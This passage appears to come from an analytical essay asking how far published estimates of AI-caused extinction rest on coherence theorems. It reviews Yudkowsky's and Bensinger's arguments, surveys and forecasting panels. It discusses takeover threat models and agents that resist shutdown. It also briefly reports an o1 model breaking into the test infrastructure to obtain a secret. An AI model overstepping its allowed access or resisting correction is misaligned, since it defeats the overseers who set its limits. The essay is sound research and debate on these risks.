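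Ngo suggested that systems might not learn to keep working for long periods if nobody trained them to. Developers have since chosen to train this ability, which weakens his hope that systems would lack it but does not show that persistence comes automatically with intelligence.

### Whether the theory makes predictions

In the second conversation, Ngo asked what successful predictions anyone had made with expected utility theory. He reasoned that if the theory describes something as deep as Yudkowsky thinks, we should have learned something surprising from it about the agents we can already observe.

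Yudkowsky answered that people want some things more than others, think some possibilities are more likely than others, and combine the two when they choose. He predicted that if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, they will look for another. He admitted that such predictions are obvious, but said that evolutionary psychology's prediction that people will enjoy sex is also obvious and still counts in that theory's favour. He added that his fear of catastrophe "doesn't take intricate complicated exotic assumptions".

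Yudkowsky's examples didn't satisfy Ngo, and Ngo had a point. People with preferential gaps also want some things more than others and find ways round regulations. The examples support the claim that people pursue goals, but they give no reason to prefer expected utility maximisation to weaker descriptions of how people do so.

Ngo also reminded Yudkowsky of his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, in which Yudkowsky had emphasised AI that improves itself. Deep learning then produced powerful systems without self-improvement. Yudkowsky replied that his argument had been about what happens after AI becomes capable enough, and that he had missed a more boring way for progress to be fast. Ngo thought this supported his worry that Yudkowsky's argument from consequentialism to extinction also assumes nothing else will make the abstraction less relevant, even though surprises of that kind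 have happened before.

Yudkowsky didn't claim certainty. He said that if he had a theory as well confirmed as thermodynamics, he would simply tell Ngo that Ngo's machine was impossible. Because he had only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and humans, he would instead say how things looked and stay alert for a miracle.

### *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*

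Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) gives 43 numbered reasons to expect catastrophe. Most have nothing to do with coherence. They concern how far AI could surpass people, the need to succeed on the first critical attempt, the difficulty of seeing what a neural network is thinking, and the state of the research field. Four items, numbers 21 to 24, do draw on the idea:

- Item 21 contrasts beliefs with values. Reality corrects a system's false beliefs, but many different sets of values are equally coherent, so nothing similar corrects its values.
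- Item 22 proposes that general intelligence has a relatively simple core, and that alignment has no such core.
- Item 23 holds that accepting correction goes against the grain of consequentialist reasoning. An agent that wants to fetch coffee can't do it if it is dead, and MIRI failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that lets people shut it down.
- Item 24 says that the two main approaches to alignment both look unworkable, the second because it requires this unnatural willingness to accept correction.

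Item 21 would survive without the theorems, since its point is that coherence doesn't determine an agent's values. Item 22 would lose some support, though Yudkowsky could still point out that human brains do physics without having evolved for it. Items 23 and 24 would lose the most, because MIRI looked for its formula among agents with utility functions, and Thornley's proposal for shutdown depends on preferences that no utility function can represent.

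So the loss affects a few of the 43 items, but that proportion is a poor measure of its importance, because several items describe conditions that make failure worse and would matter much less if people could reliably correct AI. Yudkowsky never calls safe AI impossible. According to Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who draws on the list in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023), the list's emphasis is that people could in principle build minds with almost any properties, but probably not in time.

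### Bensinger's five premises

Bensinger wrote his argument after the philosopher David Chalmers asked for a standard version with premises and a conclusion. He warned that people's actual reasons for expecting ruin are a collection of evidence that no crisp deduction captures. His argument concerns "STEM-level AGI", meaning AI with the basic mental machinery for human-level reasoning in all the hard sciences. He thinks humanity is very likely to destroy itself within five years of learning how to build such AI.

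| Premise | Where coherence could support it | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It is hard to stop such systems from wanting to kill humans as a means to other ends. | As a reason to expect goals, and as a reason to think correctable systems unnatural | The value of agents, the demands of scientific work, the example of human evolution |
| 2. It is hard to make them value human survival. | Hardly at all, since coherence doesn't determine values | The complexity of human values, the variety of possible minds |
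| 3. Developers will soon make them capable of killing everyone. | Nowhere | The limits of human brains, the ease of scaling software |
| 4. If no breakthrough in alignment or global coordination is likely, the first three premises make ruin very likely. | Nowhere | The first three premises themselves |
| 5. No such breakthrough is likely in time. | Indirectly, by making some technical solutions look hopeless | Slow research, opaque systems, weak political attention |

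For the first premise, Bensinger argues that such systems will pursue goals by default, that most goals would give them reason to kill humans if doing so were reliable enough and took few enough resources, and that even careful developers will struggle to remove this incentive. He supports the claim that they will pursue goals by default by citing Yudkowsky's essay on coherent decisions and Grace's essay on pressure towards coherence.

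Coherence is only one of his reasons. He also argues that science requires a system to direct its thinking at a tiny number of useful questions, and that it will be hard to stop a system that is strategic about its own thoughts from being strategic about the world. His definition of a goal is also broad. A system can have several goals that change over time, its parts can work against each other, and it need not be consistent on reflection. It only has to steer towards outcomes, unlike a wasp that repeats the same reflex whatever happens.

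The weak definition protects Bensinger's claim about goals from EJT's criticism, but it makes his next claim harder to defend, because a system with several shifting goals may not pursue any of them far enough to kill everyone. Bensinger partly answers this by specifying an easy and reliable opportunity. Even weak motives could be enough if taking over required almost no effort, as with Carlsmith's superintelligent couch potato. The argument then depends heavily on the third premise, which concerns capability.

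His third claim, that even careful developers will struggle, depends more on coherence arguments. He cites the failed search for a coherent account of correctable agents, and Yudkowsky's view that such agents are unnatural. If we stop assuming utility functions, there are more designs to try. But he also has separate reasons for pessimism. For example, limiting how hard a system tries may make it less useful, and a system limited in this way might build a successor that isn't.

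*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* suggests that rules or virtues could make an AI safe even if its motives weren't very human. Those rules or virtues would only have to produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets. The essay acknowledges that an AI with some long-term goals might look for the nearest harmful plan that its rules permit, as Yudkowsky's moneymaker gets round a regulation. This is a serious problem for rule-following AI, and it can arise even if the AI's preferences are incomplete.

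### The ten basic reasons

Bensinger's shorter MIRI list, *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, gives ten reasons, none of which relies on a coherence theorem. He attributes the danger to plans and explicitly rejects the idea that it comes from something mysterious about "agents".

Bensinger thinks that carrying out a random plan for inventing a fast simulation of a human brain would very probably kill everyone. The plan would be picked from all those that would succeed, with shorter plans more likely to be chosen. Such plans usually require a lot of knowledge and technology, and they succeed more often if they also gather resources and remove threats. Humans are both a source of resources and a potential threat.

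This argument doesn't assume coherence, because a plan has no preferences. But counting plans doesn't show which ones an AI will produce, and Thorstad found the same weakness in the power-seeking theorems. Bensinger addresses this with another reason on the list, that current techniques will produce systems more like random plans than like the plans of brilliant, well-meaning people. He argues that even a system trained to imitate humans need not work like a human, just as a weather model need not be a cloud.

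Much of the argument now depends on that claim about training, which researchers can test. A theorem about rational agents would not change how likely the claim is. The timing of such AI, another item on the list, matters at least as much to Bensinger's conclusion. He says he would be outright optimistic if he learned that such AI was 200 years away, so his estimate depends on timing in a way that it doesn't depend on coherence.

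### How AI comes to want things in the 2025 book

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Their claim is conditional on somebody building it, which people could choose not to do, so it isn't an estimate of how likely catastrophe is overall.

The book attributes wanting to training, because rewarding success on difficult tasks also rewards persistence. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of OpenAI's o1 model attempting a hacking exercise in which the testers had failed to start the target server. The model found a way into the system running the test, started the server itself and got the secret. A system that behaves this way acts as if it wants to succeed, whether or not it feels anything.

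They then argue that training will not give AI the wants its developers intended. Natural selection favoured people who had surviving children, yet people invented contraception. Similarly, they expect AI to acquire strange preferences that fit its training but lead to different behaviour once it has more options. Neither step requires the AI to have a complete set of preferences.

Critics have mostly attacked this part of the book. Some complain that it offers almost no experimental evidence. Others say that evolution is a bad comparison, because evolution changes only DNA, whereas training adjusts every connection in a network. Defenders reply that developers choose little more than the rule for making those adjustments. The philosopher Will MacAskill and the editor Clara Collier complained that the book's argument had changed too little from earlier versions, despite a decade of progress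 in deep learning.

One reader defended the conclusion without assuming that AI would have strange preferences. The reader argued that an AI optimising for anything that doesn't fully capture what humans collectively want would be disastrous, even if its values were fairly close to ours. This argument is simpler but relies more on maximisation, because a system with slightly different values is most dangerous if it pursues them to the limit. The coherence argument was supposed to establish that it would.

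Thorstad has also begun a series of blog posts responding to the book. His earlier criticism of instrumental convergence applies directly to the book, because an AI could want things and persist without wanting anything badly enough to disempower humanity.

### Whether coherence is the core of the argument

Some defenders put coherence theorems at the core of their case. In an online discussion, one argued that the case for doom has always concerned general systems that can reshape the world by themselves, not AI systems like a simple program that plays a shooting game, which nobody expects to end the world. The theorems are supposed to show that any such general system will behave approximately like an ideal agent from game theory. This defender concluded that if current models seem safe, that shows only that they aren't yet the kind of system the argument concerns.

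On this reading, the case for AI catastrophe is much weaker without the theorems, because they were the reason to expect generally capable systems to be dangerous in the predicted way. Without them, the good behaviour of increasingly capable models becomes evidence about later models, though it may be weak evidence, and so does their bad behaviour.

Another defender made the more modest claim that for any capable agent with incomplete preferences, there is usually a similarly powerful agent with complete ones, and it is often simpler. This defender argued that people who want to rely on incomplete preferences should therefore show that training won't produce the simpler agent. That is a fair demand of someone proposing a safe design. But someone who puts the risk above 90% also needs evidence about what training will do, because the existence of a simpler agent doesn't show that training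 will find it.

Yudkowsky objects to treating any one concept as his core argument. He told Ngo that he hadn't talked much about consequentialism until people started arguing with him about it. He would have emphasised something else if he had faced different critics. Bensinger's lists are consistent with this, since coherence is one of several supports in the first and is absent from the second.

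The published arguments therefore support the view that coherence illustrates a case based mainly on competence and training. In the dialogues, however, Yudkowsky uses coherence to explain why abilities learned on one problem, along with a drive towards outcomes, should carry over to everything else. Apart from coherence, his evidence for this is the history of a single species, humans, and the evolution that produced it.

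### What happens to the numbers

None of these writers derives a probability from a formula, so we can only illustrate how sensitive an estimate like theirs would be to changes in its premises. Suppose someone is 98% sure that advanced AI will pursue goals, 95% sure that developers won't be able to make it correctable, and 97% sure of everything else the case requires, with each figure conditional on the earlier premises. Their estimate of the probability of catastrophe is about 90%. If losing the coherence theorems reduces the first figure to 90%, the estimate falls to 83%. If new design options reduce the second figure to 70% instead, the estimate falls to 67%.

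The second fall is probably too large, because designs such as Thornley's are unproven and Bensinger's argument also covers careless developers, who might not use them.

Yudkowsky's own estimate may be less sensitive than this. He said that much of his pessimism about miracles (favourable surprises) came from how badly prepared humanity is to use one. Suppose he thought there was a 30% chance of a miracle and a 25% chance that people would make good use of it, so that the chance of rescue was 7.5%. If the failure of the theorems raised the chance of a miracle to 50%, the chance of rescue would rise only to 12.5%.

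A very high estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe can survive without the coherence argument, but it is harder to justify. To reach 95% with five independent premises, a person must be about 99% sure of each one. A theorem that applied to every capable agent could have provided that much confidence in the premise about goals. Evidence from evolution, from training and from agents that work around obstacles can make the premise likely, but the people who study that evidence still disagree about what goals current systems have, and whether they have any beyond the task they are given.

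## What surveys, forecasting panels and other estimates rest on

Few publicly quoted risk figures come with an argument as explicit as the one behind Carlsmith's 5%, or even with partial reasons like those Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger give for their much higher estimates. Surveys mostly collect numbers. Forecasting panels also collect some reasons, and a few individuals have published theirs. How much a figure relies on the coherence argument depends on the reasons behind it and on the event it describes.

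### The AI Impacts surveys

The most quoted figures come from surveys of AI researchers, a series that Katja Grace leads. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the main question about extreme outcomes, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This outcome is close to catastrophe as defined here, and the question has no time limit.

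AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. The mean answer to the main question was 18.3% and the median was 10%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more.

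*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the median answer to the same question was 5% in the 2023 round. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the mean as 16.2%. So the median doubled while the mean rose by about two points. The median reaches 10% once half the respondents answer 10% or more, and 51% did so in 2024 when AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question.

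Survey answers depend to a surprising degree on how the question is worded. In 2023, the median probability was 5% for catastrophe caused by AI advances in general but 10% for catastrophe caused by human inability to control advanced AI, even though the second category is narrower. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the share of respondents who gave at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51% across versions of the question. Answers about timing vary in a similar way. In 2024, researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not expect every occupation to be automated until 2098. Respondents who worked out their answers from a single account of how AI will develop would not produce gaps like these.

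Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the extinction question. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading companies, which publish less than they used to. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they appeared. In December 2024, 34% of respondents preferred slower AI development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The questions differed, but opinion may well have shifted.

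The closest the survey comes to collecting reasons is a question about how much concern various scenarios for the next thirty years deserve. Of the respondents, 46% said that powerful AI with badly chosen goals deserved substantial or extreme concern. About 70% said the same of dangerous groups using AI to make things like engineered viruses, and 83% of the spread of false information. We can't translate these ratings into shares of the 10%, because most of the scenarios fall well short of extinction. But they suggest that many respondents had misuse in mind, which doesn't require AI to have goals.

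### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) collects forecasts from both subject experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events). In its 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* repeats the 3% figure.

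FRI then tried to find out why such people disagree. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), it brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The two groups discussed their reasons at length, but neither moved far towards the other.

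The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. FRI calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the twenty-point gap by only about one percentage point. The two groups expected fairly similar things from AI in the near term but disagreed about how fast the world would change after that, how well people would respond, and how much evidence an extraordinary claim needs. When FRI asked about a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were much closer, at 40% and 30%.

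Those disagreements mostly concern two of the five shared premises, opportunity and failure to correct. None of them is about whether rational agents maximise expected utility, so a new proof of the coherence theorem would give these sceptics little reason to change their minds.

FRI's newest figures come from a panel it surveyed in May and June 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* counts an event as a catastrophe only if it kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities of an AI-related catastrophe:

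| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Forecasters on both sides wrote that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity. These reasons again concern competence and failure to correct. FRI's definition of catastrophe also leaves out disempowerment, so AI systems could permanently take control of the world without meeting it, as long as enough people survived.

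Other panels define catastrophe even more loosely. IDM reports that 272 experts convened by MIT researchers judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. In that study, losses of $100 billion were enough to count as catastrophic.

### Ord, Christiano and Hendrycks

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next hundred years at one in ten. He started from the common expert view that AI has roughly a 50% chance of outperforming people at almost every task within the century, so his figure implies about a 20% chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives. His main reason is the argument from competence, which says that humans control the planet because of their mental abilities and could lose control to something with greater ones.

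Coherence is implicit in Ord's account. To explain why AI would resist being switched off, he describes a system that maximises its reward, an idea he takes from reinforcement learning rather than from a theorem. Someone who now doubts that trained systems maximise anything might lower the 20% to 15%, which would reduce Ord's estimate from 10% to 7.5%.

Christiano published a breakdown of his estimate in *My views on "doom"* (2023):

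- He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover. Of this, 15 points came from systems that people build and 7 from systems that those systems build later.
- He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of building AI that makes human labour obsolete. Takeover accounted for 11 points, and other causes such as war for 9.
- He gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future in those ten years. This adds the 22 points for takeover, the 9 for deaths from other causes, and 15 for other mistakes, such as creating a permanent dystopia.

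*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists only the 46% from Christiano, alongside other people's estimates, though it warns that definitions of doom vary. More than half of that 46% comes from events in which AI doesn't take over. If losing the coherence argument cut his estimate of the chance of AI takeover by a quarter, the 46% would fall only to about 40%.

Christiano gave no argument with these numbers, but he had described the danger in *What failure looks like* (2019), arguing from training and selection. He expected developers to train AI to pursue what they can measure instead of what they want, and thought that training might favour systems that seek influence because they perform well. In September 2026 he said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction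 warning*).

*The AI Risk Spectrum* gives Hendrycks's estimate as more than 80% but doesn't specify the event or the period. His best-known argument, which is about selection, doesn't require agents to be coherent. But he also co-wrote *Utility Engineering*, the study that fitted utilities to language models' choices. If coherence now adds to his concern, it is probably because he has measured it in existing models, and those measurements wouldn't change if the coherence theorems failed.

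Several researchers at leading AI companies have also given figures. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) says that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no time limit, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The Los Angeles Times attributes the fear to the growing independence of AI agents and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. This is the argument from training, but the newspaper's explanation doesn't show how Hubinger arrived at his number.

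### The estimates side by side

In the last column, "premise" means the estimate's author cites coherence to support a step in the argument. "Background" means the reasoning uses a related idea, such as an agent that maximises reward, without depending on a theorem.

| Estimate | Date | Event and period | Reasons given | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey: median 10%, mean 18.3% | Dec 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no time limit | None | Unknown |
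| FRI tournament: experts 3%, superforecasters 0.4% | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | None quoted with the figures | Unknown |
| FRI collaboration: concerned 20%, sceptics 0.12% | Published 2024 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | Speed of change, human response, burden of proof | Not at all |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel: 2% or 10%, depending on progress | May–June 2026 | More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | Time to adapt, warning events | Not at all |
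| Ord: 10% | 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | Competence, difficulty of alignment | Background |
| Christiano: 22% | 2023 | AI takeover | Training and selection, in earlier work | Not at all |
| Hendrycks: above 80% | Listed 2025 | Unspecified | Selection, in other work | Background |
| Hubinger: above 10% | Sept 2026 | Extinction within a decade | None quoted with the figure | Unknown |
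| Carlsmith: 5%, later above 10% | 2021–22 | Existential catastrophe by 2070 | Six premises | Background |
| Bensinger: "very likely" | 2023 | Ruin within five years of learning to build the AI | Five premises | Premise, with other support |

Coherence is a stated premise in only one of these estimates, and even there it has other support.

### Conclusions without their arguments

An estimate can rest partly on the coherence argument even if the person who gave it has never heard of a coherence theorem. Omohundro's claim that almost any advanced system will protect itself and gather resources has reached many people who never read his derivation. A researcher might have heard it in a talk or from a colleague, found it plausible, and put the chance of catastrophe at 10% partly because of it.

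Language models are an extreme example of how an estimate can spread without the reasons behind it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their answers clustered around 10%, probably because their training data included published polls of experts. Researchers can think about the question for themselves, but many have seen those polls too.

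The surveys' history is only weak evidence about whether respondents relied on the theorem. EJT's refutation appeared in early 2023, and the median rose between the 2023 and 2024 rounds. If most respondents had relied on the theorem and heard that it had failed, we would expect the median to have fallen. But most of them had probably never read the refutation, and large improvements in AI over the same period could have hidden a small effect.

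*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) draws on interviews with six researchers who work on existential risk, none of them sceptics. One of them, Victoria Krakovna, guessed that conceptual arguments made up about 60% of her reasons for concern and examples about 40%, though she said she was pulling the numbers out of the air. She thought it was still unsettled whether coherence arguments imply goal-directedness, and she called how far goal-directedness will emerge one of her big uncertainties about the level of risk. So her estimate of the risk seems to depend on whether AI will have goals, but not on the coherence arguments being sound.

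### Asking the question directly

A survey could test whether estimates depend on coherence theorems by asking for the probability of catastrophe, then asking again: "Suppose you learned that no theorem shows that capable AI must act as if it maximises expected utility. What would your answer be?" It should not ask respondents to suppose that AI *won't* have goals, because that would be evidence against the premise itself and should lower almost everyone's estimate, whatever it rests on.

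The survey would also have to ask whether respondents had believed in the theorem, since people who had already given it up would correctly report no change. And it should repeat the question with other arguments, for instance by asking respondents to suppose that training on long tasks doesn't make systems pursue goals. Someone whose estimate drops by the same amount each time may only be reacting to being asked again.

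Some respondents may rely on the conclusion of coherence theorems even if they say the theorems are irrelevant. A survey could detect this by asking them to explain in their own words why an AI would go far enough to disempower humanity. An answer such as "any intelligent agent would" relies on the claim the theorems were supposed to prove, while an answer about what developers reward does not.

Another option is to show the refutation to a random half of the respondents before asking for their estimates. AI Impacts has done something similar with an argument that AI is risky, which it presented to 500 people. But researchers' answers vary widely, so the study would need a large sample. If the standard deviation is 25 percentage points, it would need about 2,450 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point fall. The whole 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents. Asking the same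 people twice would require far fewer, but they would then know what the survey was testing.
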